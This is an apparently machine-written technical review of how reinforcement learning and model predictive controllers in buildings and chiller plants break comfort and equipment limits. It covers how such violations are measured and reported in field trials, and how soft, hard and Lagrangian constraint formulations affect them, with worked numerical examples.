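# Constraint Violations in Real-World Reinforcement Learning and Predictive Control of Buildings and Industrial Plants

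## How buildings are controlled and what counts as a violation

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems keep rooms, and often machines, within a chosen temperature range. Their energy costs about $1 trillion a year, and they cause about 15% of global greenhouse-gas emissions, according to *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026). Most follow fixed rules, but researchers and companies have tried two kinds of replacement in working buildings. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to plan actions over a coming period, applies the first action, then measures and plans again. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses data or trial and error to learn a control policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes a numerical reward.

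Reinforcement learning and predictive control both aim to save energy or money, but they must stay within limits on comfort and equipment. A constraint violation is a measured value or a command outside one of those limits. The meaning of a violation depends a good deal on which part of the system the limit belongs to.

### From the room to the cooling tower

On a hot afternoon, sunlight, people and computers warm the air in a classroom, and a fan draws it through a duct to an air handler. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical air handler at the British Columbia Institute of Technology that serves six classrooms and an office area. Dampers expel some of the returning air and mix the rest with outdoor air. If a fifth of the mixture is outdoor air at 32 °C and the rest is room air at 24 °C, the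 mixture reaches the filter at 25.6 °C. It then passes over a coil of pipes filled with chilled water, loses heat and moisture, and returns to the rooms.

Chilled water typically flows to the coils at 38 to 45 °F (about 3 to 7 °C) and returns 10 to 20 °F (6 to 11 K) warmer, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work* (2023). A chiller, in effect a large refrigerator for water, removes the heat the water has picked up. A refrigerant absorbs this heat in the chiller's evaporator and turns to gas. A compressor drives the gas into a condenser, where it becomes liquid again and gives up its heat to a separate loop of water. This condenser water enters at 80 to 85 °F (27 to 29 °C), warms by 10 to 20 °F, and flows to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat off.

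Running a cooling tower harder uses more electricity, but it sends colder condenser water back to the chiller, whose compressor then uses less. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. Conventional rules only approximate it, which leaves room for an optimizer to improve on them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports field trials at two sites, run by DeepMind and Google with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The RL agent set the condenser water colder on average than the existing rules did, and the plant's total power use tended to be lower when it did so.

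### Setpoints and the loops beneath them

A building management system (BMS) reads the sensors along this path and commands the equipment. Many of its commands are setpoints, which are target values, such as a water temperature, for lower-level equipment to reach. A chiller with a setpoint of 44 °F repeatedly measures the temperature of the water it produces, compares it with the setpoint and adjusts its output. Such a feedback loop usually uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Several loops run at the same time. *BESTOpt* (2026), a framework for modeling buildings, gives the example of a fan-coil unit in which one controller governs the air flow and another the water flow, and both follow signals from the level above.

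Under low-level control, a room's temperature fluctuates even when the setpoint is fixed and no optimizer is involved. In the building that *NeurOpt* (2020) describes, a simple on/off controller started a room's heating about 1.5 °C below the setpoint and stopped it about 0.5 °C above, so the temperature swung by about 2 °C. Measured against a band of ±0.5 °C around the setpoint, the room would have had many violations, which is a reason to check how the baseline controller (the existing rule-based or feedback controller) performed on the same measure.

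A set of programmed rules above the loops determines which machines run and what setpoints they get. In a chiller plant, engineers call these rules the sequence of operations. An MPC or RL controller can take over this job, which is supervisory control, or it can replace a low-level loop and move the valve or switch the compressor itself, which is direct actuation. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues add two other arrangements, in which RL tunes an existing PID loop or works in combination with MPC. Researchers have tried both supervisory control and direct actuation in homes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tabulates field tests, including one in Leuven that sent on/off commands, one in Dübendorf, Switzerland, that adjusted a floor-heating valve, and one in Knoxville, Tennessee, that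 chose between a high and a low setpoint.

Supervisory control leaves the manufacturer's protections in place. Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, describe a heat pump's device-level controls as PID loops with extra logic that protects the equipment, and their own controller only adjusted the setpoint above it. The drawback is less direct control over what the equipment does. The two controllers that Mulayim and colleagues tested in an Indiana house planned in kilowatts, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures in half-degree steps. Software therefore sent the thermostat a rounded version of the planned temperature, on the assumption that the heat pump would track it. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*,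 had a similar problem in an occupied Swiss house. They updated the heat pump's supply-water setpoint every minute, in bounded steps, so that the heat delivered over each 15 minutes would match the plan.

### One cooling decision, made two ways

Suppose that at 4 pm a house is at 21 °C, the top of its comfort band of 19 to 21 °C. It is 32 °C outdoors, and sunlight and appliances add 1 kW of heat. Electricity costs 14.3 cents per kilowatt-hour until 5 pm and 21.4 cents afterwards, the prices used in simulations by Dierking and colleagues. Should the air conditioner hold the house at 21 °C or cool it further before the price rises?

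MPC needs a model to answer this. One of the simplest treats the house as a single store of heat that leaks to the outdoors:

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + (1 − a)·R·(q(k) + w(k))

T(k) is the indoor temperature at hour k, and q(k) is the heat supplied by the equipment in kilowatts, negative for cooling. R is the thermal resistance of the building's shell in °C per kilowatt. The disturbance w(k) is the outdoor temperature divided by R, plus the heat from sun, people and appliances. The factor a, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly the present temperature persists into the next hour. With a = 0.9 and R = 2, round numbers close to those in Dierking and colleagues, the disturbance is 32/2 + 1 = 17 kW. Without cooling, the house would reach 22.3 °C by 5 pm, and each kilowatt of cooling lowers that temperature by 0.2 °C.

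In this example, the state is the current temperature, the action is the cooling power for the next hour, and the horizon (how far ahead the controller plans) is two hours. Holding the house at 21 °C takes 6.5 kW of cooling in each hour. The controller could instead cool the house to 20 °C by 5 pm, which takes 11.5 kW, and let it drift back to 21 °C by 6 pm, which takes 2 kW. If the equipment removes 3 kWh of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, the first plan costs 77 cents and the second 69 cents, even though the second removes slightly more heat in total. MPC selects the second plan but carries out only its first hour, then measures the temperature at 5 pm and plans again. Horizons are longer in practice. Mulayim and colleagues planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps, while Shi and Jones planned 8 hours ahead in 15-minute steps in the Swiss house.

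An RL agent can face the same afternoon without anyone having written down the equation. Its state is a list of readings, perhaps the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time and the price. Its action is again the cooling power, or a setpoint that leads to it. The reward is a number that arrives after each step. In this case it is minus the hour's electricity cost, less some charge for time outside the comfort band. The agent learns an action value, Q(s, u), which is the total reward to expect from taking action u in state s and following its policy from then on. A common way to learn it, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

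Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions u′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards; over two hours it can be 1. Say the agent starts with a pessimistic estimate of −0.90 dollars for cooling to 20 °C. It tries this, pays 55 cents in the first hour, and already estimates the best continuation at −0.14, for a total of −0.69. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from −0.90 to about −0.88. After many similar afternoons it should settle near −0.69, against −0.77 for holding 21 °C, and the agent will prefer to pre-cool. Some of the actions it tries along the way will be poor.

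Luo and colleagues' agent worked on a larger version of this problem. Its state was 50 sensor readings, refreshed every five minutes. Its action was a set of 12 choices, including water temperatures, flows and the number of machines to run. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used in five minutes. The agent trained neural networks to predict average power over the next 15 minutes directly from past records, instead of using the step-by-step update above.

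RL and MPC overlap. Mulayim and colleagues built the same type of thermal model into both their RL agent and their MPC controller. Engineers fitted the MPC model once, in advance, whereas the RL agent kept adjusting its model and cost weights every midnight.

### Three kinds of limit

Action constraints limit the command itself. In one of Luo and colleagues' chiller plants, a chiller's temperature setpoint had to be between 40 and 52 °F, and at most three chillers could run for mechanical cooling. A program can check a command against such limits before sending it, so the designers could guarantee that the agent would never recommend a command outside them.

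A comfort limit, or a limit on an industrial process, applies to a later sensor reading. It is an observation constraint, and the controller can only predict whether it will hold. In the example above, suppose that the outdoor temperature between 5 and 6 pm turns out to be 35 °C instead of the forecast 32 °C. The planned 2 kW of cooling then leaves the house at 21.3 °C. Every command was within bounds, and the room still broke its limit. (Had the command been a setpoint of 21 °C, the thermostat's own loop would have cooled harder, as far as its capacity allowed. Supervisory control absorbs some forecast errors in this way.)

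Occupants are harder to forecast than weather. During one of Shi and Jones's field runs, the indoor temperature dropped briefly on about the fourth day because someone had opened a window. Delay also makes control harder. With a = 0.9, half of any temperature error remains after six and a half hours if nothing corrects it, so a controller that waits for a violation before acting may be hours too late. Delays also differ within one plant. Luo and colleagues found that a change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, while the order in which chillers start affects how evenly they wear over several weeks.

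Whether a limit is violated also depends on which sensor is used to check it. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, and the agent learned that it could set a chiller to 47 °F and still satisfy the limit. They present this as a useful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, and it may well have been. But if the sensor in the shared pipe was the one that had drifted, the water was actually above 45 °F and the log would have contained no violation.

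Equipment protection falls between the other two kinds. Luo and colleagues had a rule that chillers should not turn on and off more than once every two hours, since frequent cycling is bad for them. A timer can check the command against that rule. Obeying it safely also requires a forecast of the cooling load, because a plant that shuts down one of its chillers has to manage with the rest for the next two hours. Other protective limits concern pressures or flows that only a sensor can confirm.

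In total their agent had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. The first group needed a guarantee. For the second, a small amount of violation was tolerable, which is the usual position in this field and the reason that it matters how one measures the amount. (Whether a limit is formally hard or soft, and what safety envelope surrounds the controller, are separate design choices.)

### Rate, Kelvin-hours and worst excursion

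For a reading y with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the size of the violation is the largest of 0, L − y and y − U. The violation rate is the share of time, or of readings, for which this size is above zero. Kelvin-hours (K h) are the sum of each violation's size multiplied by its duration, so a violation of 2 K for 3 hours adds 6 K h. The worst excursion is the largest size recorded.

A room might be 0.5 K above its temperature limit for 8 hours on one day and 4 K above it for 1 hour on another.

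| Measure | 0.5 K for 8 hours | 4 K for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate over 24 hours | 33% | 4% |
| Kelvin-hours | 4 K h | 4 K h |
| Worst excursion | 0.5 K | 4 K |
| Kelvin-hours if the limit were 0.5 K looser | 0 K h | 3.5 K h |

The first day's violation rate is eight times the second's, but the second day's worst excursion is eight times as large, and both days have the same Kelvin-hours. In an ordinary office, the second day is surely the one that brings complaints, since half a kelvin is no more than one step on the thermostat in the Indiana house. A trial that reports only its violation rate can therefore look bad because of excursions nobody felt, or look good despite a very uncomfortable afternoon. Shi and Jones prefer Kelvin-hours for their controller because the violation rate doesn't distinguish shallow excursions from deep ones. That is a fair argument against the rate,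 but the table shows that Kelvin-hours don't distinguish long, shallow excursions from short, deep ones.

As the last row of the table shows, all these figures depend on where the limit is set. *ThermoLLM* (2026) counts a violation when the predicted mean vote, a scale of expected thermal sensation on which zero is neutral, is more than 0.5 from zero. It notes that an earlier study reported lower percentages because it allowed 0.7. The figures also depend on which temperature is measured. In the Swiss house, Shi and Jones used a weighted average of room and floor temperature, with weights of 26/35 and 9/35 calibrated from the residents' feedback. With the room at 21 °C and the floor at 25 °C, that average is 22.0 °C, which is above the usual lower limit of 21.5 °C. By air temperature alone, this would have been a violation of half a kelvin. The lower limit also fell to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine,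 again because of the residents' feedback.

The violation rate also depends on the denominator. If people occupy the room for ten hours, including all eight warm ones, the first day's violation rate is 80% of occupied time instead of 33% of the day. Kelvin-hours add up over a trial, and *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) argues that this makes buildings hard to compare. Averaging over rooms can hide a bad one. BOPTEST, a widely used set of simulated test buildings, follows IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, which adds up the Kelvin-hours in all zones and divides by the number of zones. Four Kelvin-hours in one bedroom and none in three other rooms are therefore reported as 1 K h per zone.

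Building engineers faced this difficulty before anyone used learning controllers, and one response was to combine several measures. British guidance on overheating, CIBSE's *TM52 Limits of Thermal Comfort*, has three tests, which the software company IES describes in *Adaptive Comfort Criteria*. The first allows the temperature to exceed a comfort threshold by 1 K or more for at most 3% of occupied hours. The second limits the severity within any one day to a weighted exceedance of 6, and the third sets an absolute maximum of 4 K above the threshold. A room is classed as overheating if it fails any two tests. The day with one hour at 4 K just passes the second and third. Differences are rounded to whole degrees, so a room that was 0.4 K too warm all summer would record no exceedance.

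Violations also need to be read alongside the savings. In a one-week simulation of cooling in the Indiana house, Dierking and colleagues compared two very simple controllers with an "omniscient" one that had a perfect model and perfect forecasts. At a constant electricity price, the simple controllers saved $1.15 and the omniscient one $1.00. The omniscient controller finds the cheapest plan that stays within the limits, so the simple controllers could only save more by breaking a limit. They caused 0.16 K h of discomfort, mostly as the house returned to its occupied temperature. That amount is trivial, and Dierking and colleagues treat it as such, but comparing savings alone would make the simple controllers look better than the optimum.

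None of these measures accounts for the consequences of a violation. An office that is half a kelvin too warm causes mild discomfort at most. Restarting a chiller too soon may cause no discomfort but still shorten its working life. Chilled water also cools CAT scanners, X-ray machines and hydraulic equipment, according to EPA. The same half kelvin might be harmless to one of these and stop another. In June 2026, the chillers of a data center at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, failed during record heat. The hospital declared a critical incident and postponed some appointments, as the Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported in *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). The equipment broke down and no optimizer was at fault, but the incident shows what a cooling limit can protect. Violations of such a limit should not be added to the same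 total as violations of a bedroom's temperature band.

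## What the published field trials can and cannot show

Field trials are the only direct evidence of how often optimizing controllers break their limits in real buildings, and they are rare. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,892 relevant HVAC papers since 1997, only 4% of which reported field work. Their review of that 4% is the most complete so far. It is mainly about savings, but several of the weaknesses it found in the trials also affect the evidence on violations.

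The reviewers searched Google Scholar, Scopus and publishers' databases for peer-reviewed papers, excluding theses, white papers and technical reports. Many papers lacked basic information, so the reviewers contacted researchers about 45 of them, and 26 of the 32 researchers replied. The final review covers 104 papers describing 206 tests. Homes account for 24 papers and 52 tests, and commercial buildings, which here include schools, hospitals and university offices, account for 80 papers and 154 tests. Forty-five of the tests took place in laboratories, which typically have no regular occupants who might open windows or complain about conditions.

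RL appears in 16 of the papers, two of which also tried MPC, and accounts for 23 of the tests, or about 11%. Only three of the RL tests were in homes, and they lasted 13 days in total. The trial by Mulayim and colleagues in the Indiana house came later. General statements about field trials therefore mostly describe MPC.

### Three filters for savings

A savings figure compares the energy a building used with the energy it would have used under its baseline controller, with the same weather and occupants. Researchers have to estimate the baseline energy use because they cannot measure it. Khabbazi and colleagues removed three groups of tests whose estimates they distrusted, as well as tests whose papers did not fully describe the protocol.

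| Reason for removal | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| (All tests) | | 206 |
| Simulated baseline | 54 | 152 |
| Small part of a building, or a very small building | 70 | 82 |
| Less than seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Incomplete description | 16 | 53 |

The first filter requires a measured baseline, in which the old controller ran the same building at another time, usually with a correction for weather. The alternative is to simulate the old controller, but a building model's prediction error is often as large as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune these models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish could unintentionally bias the tuning. Tests with simulated baselines reported higher average savings in both homes and commercial buildings, but the samples were too small for a statistical test.

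The second filter requires control of a whole building or a large part of one, because heat moves between rooms and a trial in only a few of them can overstate savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) calculated the size of this error in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. In their simulated example, a room loses 45 W to the outdoors for each kelvin of temperature difference and exchanges 90 W per kelvin with the rest of the building. If a controller keeps this room 1 K cooler in winter, the room's heater supplies 135 W less, but heaters in the neighboring rooms must supply 90 W more to keep those rooms at their usual temperature. The building therefore saves 45 W, a third of the apparent amount.

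With steady prices, the overestimate as a fraction of the true saving equals the ratio of the two conductances, here 90/45, or 200%. Any apparent saving in a room with no outside wall is false, because there is nothing to save. Over five cold days with varying electricity prices, the simulated controller appeared to save $1.83 but actually saved $0.62.

The field data point the same way. Commercial tests on part of a building reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Some of the gap may be real, since a few rooms are probably easier to control well than a whole building. But 46 of the 80 commercial papers controlled less than a whole building, and Khabbazi and Kircher found that none of the 46 explicitly corrected for heat from the neighbors. The same omission could hide violations. If the neighbors'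 heaters were already at full power, those rooms would get colder instead, and a trial that recorded only its own room would miss it. (This is an inference from the physics.)

The third filter excludes trials shorter than seven days. Reported cost savings averaged 57% in residential tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues think that heat stored in walls and floors explains the difference. A controller that lets rooms run cooler uses heat that the baseline controller stored before the trial and has to replace afterward. If a house stores 10 kWh per kelvin, ends the trial 1 K colder than it began, and needs 50 kWh of heat a day, that stored heat supplies about 7% of the heat needed in a three-day trial but less than 1% in a 30-day one.

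The 53 remaining tests came from 30 papers. Energy savings averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings, and cost savings averaged 16% and 13% respectively. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) had earlier given a higher estimate of cost savings, 15 to 25%, based on 56 commercial tests. The review of those tests, *What have we learned from field demonstrations of advanced commercial HVAC control?* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2024), had already noted that reported savings tended to be lower in longer trials and in whole-building trials.

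The reviewers judged that the other 74 papers (71%) used protocols that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Their results may still be correct, and some papers may have been judged this way only because they described their protocols incompletely. The judgment applies only to savings. A trial with a simulated energy baseline may still contain a good record of violations, because comparing a room's temperature with its limit doesn't require an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

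Even after filtering, the averages are not strong evidence. They weight each test by its length, so a single year-long trial counts as much as 52 week-long ones. Before the duration filter, only seven whole-building commercial tests had cost figures. Only 9% of papers gave a confidence interval for their savings (3 of 23 residential and 6 of 77 commercial, excluding papers to which the question did not apply).

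The averages also don't show how much the controllers reduced comfort. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation, the controller kept the room at the lowest permitted temperature most of the time, which produced most of the saving. A real controller that did the same would have little margin for a bad forecast.

### How often trials report comfort

Many of these trials allowed violations by design. According to Khabbazi and colleagues, MPC researchers often made indoor temperature limits soft, so that the controller could break them for a penalty, and RL researchers typically put a penalty in the reward. The review doesn't state how many trials reported whether violations occurred, and readers can't work out the number from its summary tables.

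The tables have a column for reported outcomes. Four of the 80 commercial rows mention comfort there:

- A school in Granada, Spain, saved 33% of its energy and improved comfort.
- An office in West Lafayette, Indiana, reduced thermal dissatisfaction by 23.1% but used more energy.
- A climate chamber in Seoul reduced predicted discomfort by 10.9%.
- An RL controller in an office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, reduced temperature violations by 68% with similar energy consumption.

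In the residential table, one row lists better temperature tracking, and another lists a house's current draw, which stayed below the 100 A limit. Only the Dübendorf row has a figure for temperature violations, but its comparison is with a simulated baseline, which the review's first filter would exclude.

These rows do not give a reporting rate, because the column lists only headline results. The row for an office building in Allschwil, Switzerland, lists only a simulated cost saving, but according to the review's text, the same seven-month trial also improved comfort. The row for Luo and colleagues' chiller plants lists only energy savings, although their agent had 24 limits on sensor readings. Finding the true rate would require checking the papers one by one, and the review's open dataset would be a good starting point.

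Later summaries have the same gap. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four field projects in California, from a single house to a university campus. It gives ranges for each project's load reduction and cost savings, but describes comfort only in words such as "maintained" and "improved".

### How a trial can miss violations

Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) give an unusually candid account of their field trial in *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*. Their MPC controller ran two floors of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California for a total of 104 days between 2020 and 2025. By their count, only 17 of 2,892 studies lasted more than 30 days in a large, occupied commercial building.

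A short trial can miss violations because they are infrequent. If a controller breaks a limit on one day in ten, and the days are independent, a seven-day trial has a 48% chance of recording no violation. After seven days without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 35% of days, and after 30 such days it is almost 10%. Hot days come in runs, so the days are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Of the 198 tests with a known duration, 82 lasted less than a week. Some of these probably missed violations for this reason, although this is inferred rather than documented.

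Mild weather has a documented effect on savings. The Berkeley controller ran for eleven days in July 2025 and used less energy than the baseline did over the rest of that summer, which Zanetti and colleagues attribute partly to milder weather. The effect on violations is again an inference. A trial in mild weather never tests the controller near the limit of its equipment. Suppose that the house in the earlier cooling example has a 7 kW air conditioner. Holding 21 °C takes 3.5 kW of cooling, half the unit's capacity, when it is 26 °C outdoors, and 9 kW when it is 37 °C. If the 37 °C heat lasted, no controller could keep the house below 25 °C.

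Zanetti and colleagues give a second reason for the low consumption in July. The controller's objective put slightly less weight on the temperature limits than in earlier tests, and nobody had retuned it for the new prices. Some of the saving therefore probably came from letting temperatures drift further. The paper reports that the controller maintained comfort and that no occupant complained, but it gives no violation figure for those days.

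Equipment faults also complicate the record. Before the spring 2025 tests, three compressors in the building's rooftop cooling units failed. The baseline controller let rooms overheat for part of the day. The MPC controller at first planned to use unavailable cooling, until the researchers changed its limits to match the broken equipment. That night it drew in cold outdoor air until some rooms were too cold, and the rooms were less uncomfortable around midday the next day. A single total for that week would mix violations that no controller could have avoided with others caused by a wrong model or deliberate overcooling.

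Summaries can also omit human intervention. Pritoni and colleagues list an "automatic response" to the failed compressors and to a wildfire during which staff closed the outdoor-air dampers. In the fuller account by Zanetti and colleagues, people noticed the compressor fault and changed the settings. During the wildfire, the controller malfunctioned because it still treated outdoor air as available. The researchers then wrote a special control mode.

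Violations near a handover between controllers can be attributed to the wrong one. A controller that leaves the walls cold at the end of its trial may cause a violation an hour later, when the baseline controller is running again. The same can happen after a breakdown. In the 2023–24 tests, the Berkeley team planned to run MPC for two weeks at a time, "subject to operational challenges", and the baseline controller otherwise. The August run lasted six days. An analyst who assigned the hours after a failure to the baseline would make MPC look better and the baseline worse, though there is no sign that the Berkeley team hid anything. It is unknown how often researchers assign those hours to the baseline or drop them altogether.

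The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, and it notes that impressive results are generally easier to publish. Some failures have therefore probably gone unpublished, but nobody has counted them. Not all the published results are favorable. Nine papers in the summary tables ran an experiment without reporting its savings, and most of those gave a simulated result instead. In a trial in nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, reported results ranged from a 91.1% energy saving to a 29.8% increase in energy use.

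Better trial design would remove some of these problems. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* points out that unrelated changes in a building can confound a before-and-after comparison. It proposes randomizing control changes instead, since researchers can switch most of them on and off. Random switching would tend to spread hot weather and equipment faults over both controllers. The first Berkeley test did something similar by alternating weeks, with 31 days of MPC and 27 of baseline. Switching every day would balance the weather better, but each controller would then start the morning with heat stored while the other was running, which is the problem behind the third filter.

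### What a violation report should contain

Khabbazi and colleagues ask future trials to describe their electricity prices, building, climate and control architecture. Violations need a similar standard. Most of the necessary data are already in a trial's logs, and the report could be as short as this invented example for an office:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | 21 to 24 °C, weekdays 8 am to 6 pm, soft |
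| Sensor | One wall sensor in each of six rooms, calibrated in May |
| Sampling interval | 5 minutes, no averaging |
| Violations, new controller | 3.1 K h in 20 days |
| Violations, baseline controller | 5.4 K h in 20 days of similar weather |
| Worst excursion | 1.8 K, room 4, on July 9 |
| Fallback time | 11 hours in three episodes |
| Overrides | Two, both to raise the fan speed in room 4 |

A long sampling interval can hide violations. If a room is 4 K above its limit for 20 minutes and 2 K below it for the other 40, its hourly average is at the limit, and an hourly log contains no violation. Naming the sensor lets readers judge whether the reading represents the room and whether anyone checked it. *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* (Pang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the relation between sensor errors and control performance as a separate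 research question.

A field trial needs to measure violations under the baseline and new controllers against the same limit, with the same sensors and over the same hours. Weather and equipment faults should also be comparable, or the trial report should at least list the differences.

Fallback is the automatic return of control to the baseline controller, and an override is a person's decision to change, restrict or switch off the tested controller's action. Both affect how to interpret the violation figures. For example, a controller might have no recorded violations because it returned control to the baseline every hot afternoon. A trial report should therefore list separately the violations during fallback and those in the first hours after each handover, and state who intervened and why.

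## Comfort as a price, a constraint or a budget

The invented report above lists an office's temperature limit as a soft constraint, which the controller may break for a penalty. A hard constraint is one the formal problem does not allow the controller to break. Designers choose between the two when they write the objective, and the choice partly determines how many violations a trial records.

Let e(k) be the energy or money that the equipment uses in step k, and c(k) the size of the temperature violation in that step. A weighted penalty charges for violations:

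minimize the expected sum of e(k) + w·c(k)

The penalty weight w sets how much a unit of violation costs relative to energy. A hard constraint has no such price:

minimize the expected sum of e(k), subject to c(k) = 0 at every step

A constrained Markov decision process lies between the two. (A Markov decision process is the formal setting of RL, with its states, actions and rewards.) It keeps a separate account of violations and limits their expected total:

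minimize the expected sum of e(k), subject to: expected sum of γᵏ·c(k) ≤ d

Here d is the allowance and γ is the discount factor. A policy can satisfy this condition and still break the temperature limit in any particular hour, as long as the expected total is small enough.

### What a penalty weight does

The house in the earlier cooling example shows how a weight works. Once its temperature has settled, keeping it 1 K warmer reduces the cooling it needs by 0.5 kW, which saves a sixth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity every hour. That is worth 2.4 cents an hour before 5 pm and 3.6 cents afterwards. If the designer sets w to 3 cents per kelvin-hour, the controller holds the limit at the lower electricity price, because the penalty exceeds the saving. At the higher price, the saving exceeds the penalty, so the controller lets the house warm up. It would not stop at 1 K, because each further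 kelvin saves as much as the last. With w at 4 cents, it would hold the limit at both prices.

A weight that works under one tariff can therefore fail under another, even if the occupants' preferences haven't changed. Something like this may have happened in the Berkeley office in July 2025, when nobody had retuned the objective for the new electricity prices.

Some controllers penalize the square of the violation, as did the ordinary MPC that Shi and Jones used for comparison. This penalizes large violations heavily but very small ones hardly at all. If the penalty were 4 cents an hour for a violation of 1 K and 16 cents for 2 K, the house would settle about 0.45 K above its limit at the higher electricity price. A penalty ten times as large would reduce the violation to 0.045 K, and larger penalties would shrink it further without eliminating it.

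A charge proportional to the violation can eliminate it if the weight exceeds a threshold (3.6 cents in this example). Control engineers call this an exact penalty. Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000) is the standard reference for MPC. Above the threshold, MPC finds the same plan as it would with a hard constraint, provided some plan can satisfy that constraint. If the house is already too cold, no plan can, so the problem with the hard constraint has no solution. The exact penalty still produces a plan, and its violation approaches the least possible as the weight grows. A limit that engineers describe as hard may therefore be a soft limit with a very large penalty in the software.

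The threshold depends on the problem, so engineers can't look it up. Choosing an enormous weight instead is risky, and *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large penalty term does harm.

### How researchers choose the weight

Researchers mostly choose reward weights by trial and error, as Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues note in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Togashi reviewed 79 studies in *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control* (2025) and found 68 reward structures. This variety makes it hard to compare violation figures between studies, since each figure partly reflects the chosen weights.

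Sometimes the weight is the software's default. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) describes simulations that mostly kept the default weights of 0.5 for energy and 0.5 for comfort, on the grounds that these balanced the two completely. But the formula also multiplies watts and degrees by scaling constants, so equal weights balance energy and comfort only if those constants match the trade-off the occupants would choose.

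*Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated environments, rescales the energy and comfort terms so that a single weight can express roughly the same trade-off in each one. This makes it easier to compare buildings, but somebody still has to decide what the trade-off should be.

### A price that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods let the learning algorithm find the weight. The designer sets the allowance d, and the algorithm starts with some price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. It trains the policy for a while at that price, estimates the resulting violations J, and then corrects the price:

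λ ← λ + η·(J − d), kept between 0 and a cap

The step size η determines how fast the penalty weight λ changes. If λ is 1, η is 0.1 and the allowance is 2 K h a week, a policy that causes 5 K h of violations in a week raises λ to 1.3. With the larger penalty, the policy learns to heat more. If violations then fall to 1.5 K h, λ drops to 1.25. Ideally, λ settles where violations roughly equal the allowance.

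This mechanism fails when the allowance d is zero. Violations cannot be negative, so J − d cannot be either, and the price can rise but never fall.

### One simulated house, soft and hard

Liebeskind and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the comfort formulation from that of the algorithm. Earlier comparisons of RL and MPC, including the field trial in the Indiana house, had given each method only one way of handling comfort. The new study is entirely simulated, using a BOPTEST model of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. The controller sets the compressor's output every 15 minutes. A family of five is at home before 7 am and after 8 pm on weekdays, and all weekend. The comfort band is centered on 22.5 °C and extends 0.5 to 3 K on either side when the family is at home and 3 to 10 K otherwise. The widths are chosen at random for each episode.

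The researchers gave MPC and two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the same penalty at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. Both RL algorithms train one neural network to choose actions and others to evaluate them. The hard version of MPC had a weight of 1,000, above the exact-penalty threshold. The hard versions of SAC and DDPG were Lagrangian, with an allowance of zero and a multiplier capped at 100. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary SAC and DDPG at a fixed weight of 100.

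The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside summer and, for the learners, over five training runs.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violations (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| Soft MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| Soft SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 |
| Soft SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Soft DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 |
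| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| Hard SAC (Lagrangian) | 2.81 | 7.49 |
| Hard DDPG (Lagrangian) | 2.76 | 12.65 |

The baseline controller tracked a temperature just above the lower limit and did not heat in advance. Half of its violations occurred in the two hours after the comfort band changed.

A weight of 2 makes 1 K h of violation count as much in this objective as 8 kWh of electricity for the whole house. A weight of 0.05 corresponds to 0.2 kWh, and a weight of 100 corresponds to 400 kWh.

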